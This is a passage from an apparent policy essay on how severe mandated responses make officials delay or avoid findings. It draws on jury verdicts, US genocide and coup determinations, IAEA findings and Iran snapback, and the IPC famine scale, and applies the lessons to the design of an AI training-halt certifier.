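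American prosecutors provide a closer parallel to an AI agency because they are professionals applying a modern law. Some states have "three strikes" laws, which require long sentences for repeat offenders. Hjalmarsson describes research by the economist David Bjerk, which found that prosecutors were almost twice as likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanour charge when such a law would otherwise apply. This suggests that even trained and experienced officials avoid a mandatory response they consider too harsh, although choosing a lesser charge is a normal part of a prosecutor's job and does not necessarily involve a false finding of fact.

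### Reluctance without lobbying

Old Bailey jurors had no financial stake in the verdict, and most defendants could not hire experts or put pressure on the court. The fall in convictions under the death penalty therefore came from the jurors' own reluctance to convict, with hardly any lobbying. An agency deciding whether an AI trigger has been met might feel the same reluctance, and developers, investors and chip makers could also spend heavily to encourage it. The jury evidence cannot show how much their spending would add to the effect.

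The reluctance might be weaker for AI. Jurors had to look at a person who might die because of their decision, whereas a training halt mostly causes companies delays and financial losses. Ending the death penalty was also a very large change in severity. Hjalmarsson lists it as an open question how large a change has to be before juries respond, so cutting a halt from 90 days to 60 might not make an agency noticeably more willing to certify. A compute shutdown that cut off hospitals or emergency services might come closer to the jurors' dilemma, because officials could expect a mistaken finding to hurt identifiable people.

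Jurors' sympathy also depended on who was on trial. After abolition, the conviction rate for violent crime rose by 30 percentage points for women and 18 for men, which implies that the death penalty had protected women from conviction more than men. An AI certifier might similarly demand more proof against a developer it considered responsible, or one the government relied on, than against an unpopular rival. A severe response would then make findings less consistent between companies as well as less frequent.

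The 1836 Act suggests an inexpensive remedy. If jurors convicted more readily once defendants could answer the case against them, an AI agency might certify more readily after giving the developer a short, formal hearing. The hearing would also give the developer another chance to delay, so it would need a strict time limit or have to happen after engineers had disconnected the affected machines.

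## American government findings of genocide and coups

Many Old Bailey jurors changed the verdict in capital cases because they could not change the penalty. A government can instead announce that a finding does not commit it to anything. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced its pause rule with Risk Reports. The State Department made such an announcement in 2004, when it found that genocide had taken place in Darfur, a region of Sudan. Ten years earlier, American officials had avoided the word "genocide" for weeks during the killing in Rwanda.

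For coups, by contrast, American law cuts off much of the aid to the new government once the State Department finds that soldiers have overthrown an elected one.

### Rwanda in 1994

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as killing, or certain other acts, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Member countries agree to prevent and punish the crime, but lawyers disagree about whether that obliges them to act against a genocide abroad. In *Genocide and Darfur*, Taft, Craner and colleagues (2004) explained to their superiors that the Secretary of State usually decides for the United States whether a genocide has occurred. Genocide is therefore the trigger and the Secretary is the certifier, but whether a response is mandated depends on how people read the treaty.

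The organised killing in Rwanda began on 6 April 1994. On 1 May, Pentagon staff warned in a discussion paper that a "Genocide finding could commit [the US government] to 'do something'". Ferroggiaro (2001) describes this and other declassified documents in *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*.

In that line, Pentagon staff were passing on a worry that State Department lawyers had expressed the day before. People often quote it as the State Department's own view, and the National Security Archive's *Characterization of Darfur violence as "genocide" had no "legal consequences" for U.S* (2011) wrongly attributes the paper to that department. Three weeks after the paper, the department's legal adviser and three assistant secretaries told Secretary of State Warren Christopher that calling the killings genocide would create no legal obligation. On 26 May Alan Kreczko, a White House legal adviser,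 gave the same advice in an email that New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quoted, but he added that a finding "will increase political pressure to do something about it".

Officials had evidence of genocide. Military intelligence analysts wrote on 9 May that Rwanda's army was pursuing a genocide to destroy the Tutsi leadership. A week later, a State Department lawyer found "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred, and the department's analysts soon estimated that between 200,000 and 500,000 people had died. Even so, on 21 May Christopher authorised officials to say only that "acts of genocide have occurred". When a reporter asked the department's spokesperson, Christine Shelley, how many acts of genocide it takes to make a genocide, she said she was not in a position to answer, according to Democracy Now!'s *Refusing to Call It Genocide*. Christopher first used the word publicly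 on 10 June, 65 days after the killing began.

The phrase "acts of genocide" resembles the partial verdicts at the Old Bailey. By using it, American officials conceded most of the facts but avoided the category that people associated with a duty to respond.

Since the lawyers had concluded that the Convention required nothing, officials by late May probably feared political consequences. According to the National Security Archive, the administration saw Rwanda as a repeat of Somalia, where it had recently been drawn into a failing UN mission. In mid-April it had told its diplomats to oppose keeping UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, a position that would have been much harder to defend during an acknowledged genocide. An expected response can therefore distort a finding even if no rule requires that response. An AI agency could face the same problem if a finding had no legal consequences but everyone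 expected it to lead to a shutdown.

Ferroggiaro writes that American officials had overwhelming evidence of genocide in Rwanda and still decided against taking a leading role. They seem to have avoided the word "genocide" because they had already decided not to intervene, so an earlier finding might have embarrassed the administration without saving anyone.

### Darfur in 2004

The violence in Darfur intensified in 2003, when two rebel groups rose against Sudan's government. The government backed Arab militias, known as the Janjaweed, against the rebels and non-Arab civilians. On 25 June 2004, William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, and three colleagues wrote that a finding of genocide would have "no immediate legal" consequences for the United States, "as opposed to moral, political or policy" ones. They noted that the department had already rejected arguments that the Genocide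 Convention obliged every member to take particular measures against genocide in other countries. They also thought a finding could spur other governments to do more.

In July 2004, the State Department sent a team to refugee camps in Chad, where it interviewed 1,136 people who had fled Darfur. Three-quarters of them reported that Sudanese soldiers had taken part in the attacks. On 9 September, Secretary of State Colin Powell told a Senate committee that genocide had occurred and might still be occurring, and that Sudan's government and the Janjaweed were responsible. He also said that "no new action is dictated by this determination" (Powell, 2004, *The Crisis in Darfur*).

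Powell's finding came 11 weeks after the lawyers' memo. That was prompt for a formal investigation in another country, but the violence had been going on for more than a year. Christopher acted sooner after the killing began, but the two took similar amounts of time once officials had the main evidence. Christopher used the word "genocide" 25 days after the lawyer's analysis of 16 May, and Powell testified within weeks of the last interviews in August.

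The better argument for decoupling concerns the quality of the finding. Powell said "genocide" instead of "acts of genocide", named those responsible and put the team's evidence online while still testifying. Powell also acknowledged the limits of the evidence and asked the United Nations for a full investigation to confirm the nature and scale of the crimes. The team had interviewed a tiny share of the 2.2 million people affected, and only people who had escaped. If the finding had committed the United States to sending troops, other officials would have had good reason to demand more proof.

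Intent was the hardest part of the definition to establish, as Taft and colleagues had warned. Powell inferred it from the attackers' conduct, which included destroying food and villages and obstructing aid. The State Department had inferred intent in a similar way for Bosnia in 1993. A government that feared the consequences of a finding could easily have used the same uncertainty to postpone a decision.

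### What the Darfur finding led to

Decoupling also removed much of what supporters of a finding had hoped to gain. Powell said that some people seemed to have been waiting for the determination before acting, then told them it required no action. In the contest model, decoupling reduces both the cost C to opponents and the benefit B to supporters. Few people will oppose a finding that changes nothing, but such a finding also does little to help people in danger.

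The day after the testimony, *Secretary of State Colin Powell's Genocide Determination* (2004) criticised this as a minimalist reading of the Convention, under which the United States could meet its duty to prevent genocide by carrying on as before. John Prendergast of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told IPS that the finding would be meaningful only if the United States backed it with more assertive action at the UN Security Council.

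The finding did have some consequences. Powell cited an article of the Convention that lets members call on the United Nations to act, and promised to propose a UN investigation. In the same testimony, he announced $20.5 million for an expanded African Union monitoring mission. But the United States was already supporting that mission, and was already negotiating a Security Council resolution under which the council would consider sanctions, including on Sudan's oil. Most of the policy would probably have been the same without the finding.

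Powell's defence was that the United States was already doing a great deal. It had provided $211 million in aid and had obtained a Security Council resolution in July that threatened Sudan with further measures. The argument that a finding adds nothing when a government is already doing everything useful conflicts with the hope that the finding would spur others, because governments that heard Powell say "genocide" required no new action could reasonably conclude the same about themselves. According to the National Security Archive, the United States also hindered the response in 2004 and 2005, when its opposition to the International Criminal Court held up peacekeeping and slowed justice for the perpetrators.

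### Other differences between Rwanda and Darfur

Rebecca Hamilton, a fellow at the National Security Archive, argues that the 2004 memo influenced Powell's decision by establishing that the word "genocide" had no legal consequences. It may have, but Christopher received much the same advice in May 1994 and still waited, so the advice alone cannot explain the difference. But Powell also stated publicly, alongside the finding, that it had no legal consequences, which helped to contain the political pressure that Kreczko had predicted.

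Officials in 2004 also knew how history had judged their predecessors. Lorne Craner, who organised the Darfur investigation, told Hamilton that Powell's instruction was "There is not going to be another Rwanda." Arab News reported that Congress had already passed a resolution calling the killing in Darfur genocide, so silence would have put the administration in open disagreement with Congress. According to The Washington Times (2004), human rights groups and Christian conservatives were also pressing hard for action. Conservative Christians were an important part of President George W. Bush's support.

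These pressures made it harder to avoid a finding, while decoupling made it easier to make one. Both would have pushed Powell toward a finding, so two cases cannot show how much each contributed, and the memory of Rwanda alone might have been enough to persuade him.

### The coup law and its missing deadline

Since the mid-1980s, a provision in the annual foreign aid budget, now called section 7008, has barred assistance to any government that came to power by overthrowing a "duly elected" leader in a military coup. It also covers coups in which the military plays a decisive role. The provision exempts programmes that promote democracy, and other laws protect much humanitarian and health aid, so governments usually lose mainly military assistance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the State Department can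 lift the ban only by reporting that a democratically elected government has taken office.

Here, the response is mandatory once the department finds that a coup has occurred, but the law sets no deadline for the finding. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that the facts trigger the ban, whether or not anyone uses the word "coup". In practice, the government's own officials decide whether the facts meet the definition, and they can avoid making a decision.

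American officials have also disputed what counts as a coup. After soldiers arrested and exiled the president of Honduras in 2009, the State Department called the event a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", because the legislature and courts had endorsed it. When Niger's army overthrew its president in 2010, the department pointed out that he had extended his rule unlawfully, which implied that he was no longer duly elected. Congress broadened the law's wording in 2010 to cover coups of any kind, and in 2012 to add those in which the military played a decisive role, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Do About Coups*. These changes made it harder to argue that a coup fell outside the law, but they did not require anyone to decide whether a coup had occurred.

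### Egypt, Myanmar and Niger

| Country | Coup | Finding | Delay | What the United States stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 3 July 2013 | None | No finding | About $1.5 billion a year in aid, $1.3 billion of it military |
| Myanmar | 1 February 2021 | 2 February 2021 | 1 day | Little aid to the government |
| Niger | 26 July 2023 | 10 October 2023 | 76 days | Nearly $200 million in aid already on hold, and a major military partnership |

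Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and held him in an undisclosed location. Newsday's *U.S. stance on Egypt coup muddies global promotion of democracy* observed that a finding of "no coup" would have contradicted undisputed facts. The Obama administration declined to say whether a coup had occurred. Reason's *Obama Administration Won't Call Morsi's Removal a 'Coup'* quotes State Department spokesperson Jen Psaki as saying, "We have determined we are not going to make a determination". Psaki argued that the law required no formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest. The administration thus avoided putting a false statement on the official record, but left the question unanswered.

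The administration then did part of what the law would have required. By October it was withholding most military aid, and officials told congressional aides that they had decided to respect the coup law without using the word "coup", according to Arab News' *US quietly observes coup law on Egypt aid, but shuns term* (2013). Powell's finding had led to no new response, whereas the Obama administration acted here without making a finding. It had done much the same in Honduras and in Niger in 2010, where suspending aid voluntarily let it restart some programmes when it chose.

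A formal finding would have taken that choice away until Egypt had an elected government again. Loss of control therefore seems to have been an important drawback of a finding, separate from the money. Similarly, an AI developer might pause voluntarily but still fight a finding that required a pause, if it could not tell when that pause would end.

The administration could have made the finding and asked Congress to restore the aid. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Egypt, Obama, Coups, and the Law* argues that it should have, because Congress had passed such an exemption for Pakistan in 2001. But Congress might have refused or attached conditions. Even without the finding, Congress made aid to Egypt available from the 2014 budget onward, with conditions, despite other laws.

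The American government made its finding on Myanmar, which it calls Burma, a day after the coup. The army had again removed an elected government, but this time a cut-off would affect little American aid and no important military partnership.

Niger mattered far more to American operations. In early 2023 the United States reportedly had more than a thousand soldiers and three drone bases there, and Niger received more State Department military assistance than any other country in West Africa. According to *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a "Coup d'Etat"* (2024), the Biden administration delayed declaring a coup to encourage the soldiers who had overthrown President Mohamed Bazoum to restore him. It condemned the takeover on the first day and paused nearly $200 million in aid in August. When the soldiers still refused to back down, it announced in October that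 a coup had taken place.

By then the administration had already imposed much of the financial loss, so saving money cannot fully explain the delay. The threat of a finding was also useful in negotiations, and the administration would have lost that leverage by making the finding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) argues more generally that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into an accomplished fact, though waiting can signal acceptance. This is a legitimate reason to wait, but it depends on the severity of the mandated response, because soldiers have little reason to bargain over a finding that would not hurt them.

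The delay did not preserve Niger's elected government or its military partnership with the United States. Section 7008 did not require American troops to leave, and the two governments kept negotiating after the coup finding, but Niger's new rulers ended military cooperation in March 2024.

### Whether delay tracks the cost

In these three cases, the United States made the finding almost at once for Myanmar, where it had little to lose, took months for Niger, where it had more to lose, and never made it where its annual aid was largest. The more useful comparison is between Myanmar and Niger, because the same administration made both findings under nearly the same law. Soldiers had plainly removed an elected leader in both countries, so the prospect of reversing the coup in Niger explains the 75-day difference better than ambiguous evidence does.

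With only three cases, this order would occur by chance one time in six even if severity had nothing to do with delay. The cases are also well-known examples rather than a random sample, so the evidence for the severity claim is even weaker than that figure implies.

Two other findings fit the pattern less well. In Burkina Faso, the department halted nearly $160 million less than four weeks after the coup of January 2022. That is not much less than the sum on hold in Niger, where the finding took almost three times as long. Niger's bases may explain the difference, but almost any case can be made to fit if such factors are added after the delay is known. In Gabon, a much less important military partner than Niger, the finding came 54 days after the coup of August 2023. This was 13 days after the finding on Niger, so officials may have waited to deal with the two together.

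Zimbabwe is a clearer exception. In 2017 its army seized key sites and pressed President Robert Mugabe to resign. Other American laws already blocked the aid that section 7008 could have restricted, so a coup finding would have cut off nothing more. The State Department still did not call it a coup. It had earlier said that Mugabe's 2013 re-election did not reflect the will of the people, which gave it a reason to doubt that he was duly elected. A dispute over definitions can evidently keep officials from making a finding even when the mandated response would add no restrictions on aid.

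### The waiver Congress added

In the 2023 budget, Congress let the Secretary of State waive section 7008's ban for individual programmes when national security requires it. The Secretary must first consult other agencies, then certify the reason to the congressional committees that control spending. The International Crisis Group noted that section 7008 previously had no waiver of its own. The waiver's stated purpose was to make the law's application more consistent and transparent.

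Like any milder response, the waiver gives officials less reason to avoid a coup finding, since it can let them keep the programmes they value most. It is narrower than the decoupling in Darfur, because a finding still cuts off aid unless the Secretary justifies an exception. The Secretary must also send that justification to Congress, so officials have to defend the exception instead of disputing whether a coup took place.

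So far there is no sign that the waiver has made findings faster. It was already available when soldiers seized power in Niger and Gabon, and both findings took longer than those on Myanmar and Burkina Faso, which came before the waiver existed. But there are too few findings to tell how long the delays would have been without it. The State Department first used the waiver in 2024, for maritime security assistance to Gabon. The version of the 2026 budget that the House passed in January keeps it.

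A finding also does not guarantee that the response will last or that officials will apply it strictly. The State Department had already invoked section 7008 for Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger when Representative McGovern (2026) urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio in August 2026 to ensure strict compliance with the coup restrictions in all three countries.

The Congressional Research Service has raised two further options for Congress: a time limit for deciding whether a coup has occurred, and a role for Congress or independent third parties in the decision. A time limit would address what happened in Egypt more directly than a waiver, because the administration relied on having no duty to decide. An AI rule that requires a halt after certification would have the same gap unless it also set a deadline for the certifier to decide.

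## Findings of nuclear non-compliance and the return of sanctions on Iran

The State Department could delay a coup finding because nobody else had a say in it. Under an arms control treaty, many governments share the decision, and most of them would share the burden of responding. In *After Detection* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detecting a violation is therefore not enough by itself. A state considering cheating cares about how the others will respond, and they may prefer to do nothing because a response could mean rearming, losing a useful treaty or risking a war. A government that wants to avoid responding benefits from calling the evidence inconclusive, as the violator does.

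Even certainty about what a state has done may not lead to a response. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors did not have to detect the withdrawal, yet China kept the UN Security Council from acting on it until North Korea's first nuclear test three years later, as Ford recounts in the Fletcher Forum.

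### The duty to report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their promises under the NPT. Each state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement, agreeing to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. If inspectors discover a breach, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors, which may then formally find the state in non-compliance. If it does, the agency's statute requires the Board to report the matter to the Security Council and tell the state to remedy the breach.

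Non-compliance is the trigger, the IAEA Board certifies it, and the mandated response is a report to the UN Security Council. The report by itself does a state little harm. But the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, so governments tend to treat a finding of non-compliance as a first step toward sanctions.

The Board has plenty of room to avoid a finding of non-compliance. The statute sets no deadline for reporting it, and its meaning has been disputed. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, complained in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that people still disagreed about the term more than 35 years after the agency adopted its model safeguards agreement. He thought some cases were clear, such as failing to declare nuclear material, producing it secretly or obstructing inspectors. Even in those cases, the Board can decline to make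 a finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one.

### Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt

Between 2003 and 2005, the director general reported breaches by four countries, and the Board handled them very differently.

| Country | Director general's report | Board's finding | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 10 November 2003 | 24 September 2005, 22 months later | February 2006 |
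| Libya | 20 February 2004 | 10 March 2004, 19 days later | Requested in the same resolution, "for information purposes only" |
| South Korea | 11 November 2004 | None | None |
| Egypt | 14 February 2005 | None | None |

The director general's 2003 report concluded that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities and breached its safeguards agreement. About three weeks earlier, the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany had visited Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections. According to Goldschmidt, this deal was the main reason the Board did not report Iran that November. In the summer of 2004, Iran told the agency it meant to resume some of the suspended work. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, then waited more than four months to report the finding.

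The Europeans were using the threat of a finding as leverage, as the Biden administration later did with Niger.

The director general described Libya's breaches in nearly the same words as Iran's, but the Board found Libya non-compliant in less than three weeks. Libya had admitted to a secret weapons programme and agreed to give it up. The Security Council welcomed its cooperation and imposed no measures, and within about two years the United States had ended its sanctions law against Libya and stopped listing it as a sponsor of terrorism. The breach was very serious and the response mild, so the quick finding fits the severity claim, but Libya's confession alone might explain the speed.

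South Korea fits the claim less well. Its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium, in small quantities, in undeclared experiments. The government disclosed the experiments itself in 2004, insisted that it had not known about them, and cooperated with inspectors. The Board agreed that the failure to report was of "serious concern" but adopted no resolution. It avoided a finding of non-compliance even though using the Libyan formula would have had almost no material consequences for South Korea. Reluctance to put South Korea in the same category as Libya probably mattered more than any penalty. Goldschmidt adds that South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and that the Board had not yet made a finding on Iran, whose violations were much worse.

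Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing enriched uranium. It had also run undeclared irradiation experiments between 1990 and 2003. Its excuses were that the rules were unclear and that its scientists had published some of the research. Goldschmidt rejects both. If publication were a defence, a state could protect a secret programme by publishing a small part of it. The quantities were not obviously trivial either, since Iran had tested centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride and the Board had taken that seriously.

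The Board had a reasonable case for treating these countries differently. Goldschmidt accepts that neither South Korea nor Egypt showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment. But he objects that, because the Board must report any non-compliance it finds, its silence could look like a ruling that none had occurred. Sparing the two countries an embarrassing finding also made the more important finding against Iran easier to dispute. Iran used the inconsistency to argue that its own referral had no legal basis, because inspectors had never reached a conclusion of "non-compliance". The director general's report on Libya had not used the word either.

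Goldschmidt proposed that the Board should treat every report on a single country as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise. He also wanted the Board to correct the South Korean and Egyptian cases by reporting them for information only. He anticipated the objection that agency officials would then stop writing such reports and put serious breaches in a less detailed annual survey. This objection applies the severity claim one stage earlier, to the people who supply the evidence. He thought the risk very low, because a cover-up could ruin the agency's credibility and the Board could soften the consequences, as it had for Libya.

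The second answer is better because it keeps the response mild. But Goldschmidt also wanted the Security Council to decide in advance that any non-compliant state that failed to cooperate fully must suspend enrichment and plutonium separation. A finding of non-compliance would then have had much more severe consequences for those states, and officials would have had more reason to avoid one.

### How snapback reversed the veto

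In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which suspended its earlier sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, restoring those sanctions in the usual way would have required a new resolution, and Russia or China could have vetoed it. The negotiators solved this with a procedure known as "snapback":

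1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran.
2. A 30-day period begins, during which the Council can vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. That resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If it fails, all the earlier sanctions return.

Normally a single permanent member can stop sanctions. Under snapback, a single permanent member could make sure they came back, by vetoing the relief.

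The trigger was also unusually easy to meet. In 2025, Britain's representative told the Council that the resolution only required a participant to give notice that it believed Iran was not complying, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On that reading, there was no certifier to lobby and no standard of proof to argue about, so disputing the facts would have achieved almost nothing.

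### An all-or-nothing penalty

Snapback restored all the sanctions together, so a participant could not restore only the arms embargo after a small breach. Critics of such a penalty point out that it leaves small breaches unanswered. Iran could exceed a limit slightly, wait, and exceed it again, expecting that nobody would end the whole deal over any one step. Snapback would also hurt the states that used it, since they would lose whatever restraint the deal still imposed on Iran. Iranian officials warned in 2025 that Iran might respond by leaving the NPT (Security Council Report, 2025).

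Events largely support the critics. France's representative told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded every limit in the deal. The three European participants did not trigger snapback until August 2025. They acted then at least partly because resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October, along with their power to trigger snapback.

The main argument for the design is deterrence. A state may accept a small, predictable penalty for a small breach, but a ruinous penalty makes even a minor violation risky if the state cannot tell when its partners will lose patience. Having only one level of sanctions also leaves less to dispute, because graduated sanctions would require a decision at each step about how serious the breach was. The threat also gave the Europeans leverage. In 2025 they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation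 with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed a new agreement with the IAEA in September, but Britain considered that Iran had not met the conditions.

The American withdrawal in 2018 makes it hard to judge how well the deterrent worked. China's representative argued that American pressure had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits. If so, by the time Iran began to exceed the limits, it had already lost much of what snapback could take away, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a state still receiving those benefits would behave. Iran did stop enriching uranium at 60%, short of the roughly 90% used in weapons, but fear of a military attack could explain that as easily as fear of sanctions.

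### From the June finding to the September sanctions

On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. As in 2005, the Board put off reporting the finding to the Security Council.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States later joined the attacks. Israel may well have attacked whatever the Board decided, but states on the Board now have reason to wonder whether a finding could help justify a war, a far more severe consequence than any in the statute. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, citing its failure to condemn the attacks, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear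 issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports. Inspectors then had much less access, which they had already complained was too limited.

Britain, France and Germany sent their snapback notification on 28 August. On 8 September South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency, introduced a resolution to continue sanctions relief, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reported that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported the resolution, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and received four, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

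A week later, by the same margin, the Council rejected a second draft, which would have extended the deal by six months. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles, among other measures.

### Who had the right to invoke it

Iran's representative told the Council that Iran had not violated the deal, the NPT or its safeguards agreement. Russia and China focused on the states accusing Iran. Russia called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the deal, and China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran "no choice but to scale back its compliance".

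In its remark, China concedes much of the factual case. This did not weaken its position, because snapback did not depend on other states agreeing about what Iran had done. The useful argument was that the three European states had not validly invoked the procedure. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), China and Russia contest the Europeans' legal and procedural standing, and conclude that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. The Europeans and like-minded Council members maintain that the notification was valid and the sanctions are binding.

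Disputes of this kind are sometimes made in good faith. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council, including the same three European governments, refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. Resolution 2231 did not say who should settle such a question, so in both years each government acted on its own reading.

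It is hard to tell how much of the Russian and Chinese resistance came from the severity of the sanctions. Both countries were at odds with the West over much else, and a Russian veto had already ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in March 2024. But the sanctions on Iran may also affect Russia directly. In an editorial published by VOA, the American government alleges that Russia breached the restored resolutions by repeatedly acquiring ballistic missiles from Iran and by supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026. If that is right, Russia has its own reasons to want the resolutions void.

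### What a veto could still stop

Snapback restored a Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations, but administering the sanctions was not automatic. Nichols (2026) explained in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council can appoint the experts only by consensus. Two members could therefore keep the panel empty by refusing to recognise it.

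Between late September 2025 and early June 2026, the committee held no meetings and approved neither the eight experts the UN Secretariat had proposed nor an American update to the list of sanctions targets. It considered 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and objected to none, but each time China and Russia wrote to repeat that they did not recognise the committee. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who would lead its committees in 2026, a deadlock that had lasted a record eight months by August, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

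Russia and China objected in March and June to discussing the sanctions, but they had no veto in those votes, and the Council overruled them both times by 11 votes to 2. On 17 September 2026, they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 members supported it. The sanctions remain in effect, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), but the Council has no independent experts to tell it who is breaking them. France said it would study other ways to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team run by willing governments, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel.

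Eight days before that veto, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council, about 15 months after the June 2025 finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The delay may have been shorter for part of the case, since the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates a non-compliance finding to June 2026 and links it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

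More states voted for this report than had voted for the finding in 2025, although the report was formally the more serious step. By then it could do Iran little further harm, because the old sanctions were already back and Russia and China could veto new ones. The larger vote fits the severity claim, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the case against Iran had become stronger during a year when inspectors could not verify its stockpile of enriched uranium.

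Iran still denied any non-compliance and blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the lack of access. Its ambassador called safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". The Arms Control Association reported that in late September, seven months into a new war with Israel and the United States, President Masoud Pezeshkian offered to accept verification as part of a wider agreement, but talks remained stalled.

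### Automatic responses between rivals

Snapback worked as its designers intended. It brought six Security Council resolutions back into force against the wishes of two permanent members, and lobbying over the evidence could not have prevented this. The dispute moved to whether the right states had invoked snapback in the right way, which the procedure had left open, and to the later steps that still needed everyone's consent.

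Rival states could close some of those gaps when they draft an agreement. They could appoint monitors in advance, renew the monitors' mandate by default, and name a tribunal to rule within weeks on whether a notification was valid. Each term would be harder to negotiate because it would make the response harder to escape. A state that expects to be penalized may accept an automatic penalty because it sees a way to contest it later.

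Unlike many other responses, sanctions can work without the accused state's cooperation, because other countries freeze the assets and refuse the arms deals. A halt to AI training under an agreement between the United States and China would depend on the accused state switching off its own machines. If it called the notification invalid and kept training, the other side could apply outside pressure, which might take years to work, or resume its own training, which would restart the race the agreement was meant to stop.

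## The five-phase famine scale

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the main international system for measuring hunger crises, sorts places into five phases, whereas snapback restored every sanction at once, however small the breach. IPC analysts can report worsening hunger long before anyone has to decide whether it amounts to famine, so the system is a good test of whether a graduated scale reduces disputes over findings.

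Food analysts in Somalia developed the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) in 2004. Before then, several agencies often assessed the same country separately and reached different conclusions, which slowed aid. The IPC now works in more than 30 countries and guides about $6 billion of humanitarian aid a year, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz and colleagues, 2025).

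Each phase is a trigger, but none has a legally mandated response. The IPC does not issue official declarations of famine, but governments and UN bodies may do so after considering its findings, as Kekatos (2025) explains in *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger*. The upper phases still have serious consequences. IPC guidance calls for urgent action from phase 3 upwards, donors use the phases to direct money, and the International Court of Justice has received IPC figures as evidence. During a war, a famine finding is also close to an accusation against whoever is keeping food out.

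### How an area reaches each phase

The table describes the phases and shows how many people the IPC (2026) placed in each one when it analysed 60 areas of Uganda in August.

| Phase | Name | Typical conditions | People in the Ugandan areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | People can meet their basic needs | 9.4 million |
| 2 | Stressed | People eat just enough but struggle to afford other essentials | 8.0 million |
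| 3 | Crisis | People go short of food, or avoid it only by selling what they need to earn a living | 3.4 million |
| 4 | Emergency | Extreme food shortages, with a fast-growing risk of death | 235,000 |
| 5 | Catastrophe (for households) or Famine (for areas) | Starvation and destitution | 0 |

An area enters phase 3 (Crisis) when at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse. Across the Ugandan areas, 17% of people were in phase 3 or worse, but the share was 42% in the Karamoja region, where every district was in Crisis.

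Famine has three numerical conditions, which the IPC (2025) sets out in a factsheet:

- At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

A household can therefore be in Catastrophe in an area that is not in Famine.

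The 30% condition compares children's weight with their height. Aid workers in a war zone often have only a tape measure for the upper arm, for which the usual threshold is 15%. The evidence may also be incomplete. According to International IDEA's *Palestine* (2025), an area counts as in famine if it clearly meets two of the three conditions and has probably met the third.

In each country, a working group of people from UN agencies, charities, and national and local institutions meets privately two to four times a year. Its members must agree on a phase for every area and on the number of people in each phase. When government officials take part, they help decide a finding about their own government's conduct.

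If the analysts find famine or cannot agree, the IPC can call in its Famine Review Committee, a small group of outside specialists, mostly from universities, who check whether the analysis is rigorous and neutral. IPC managers chair the committee.

### Crowding just below 20%

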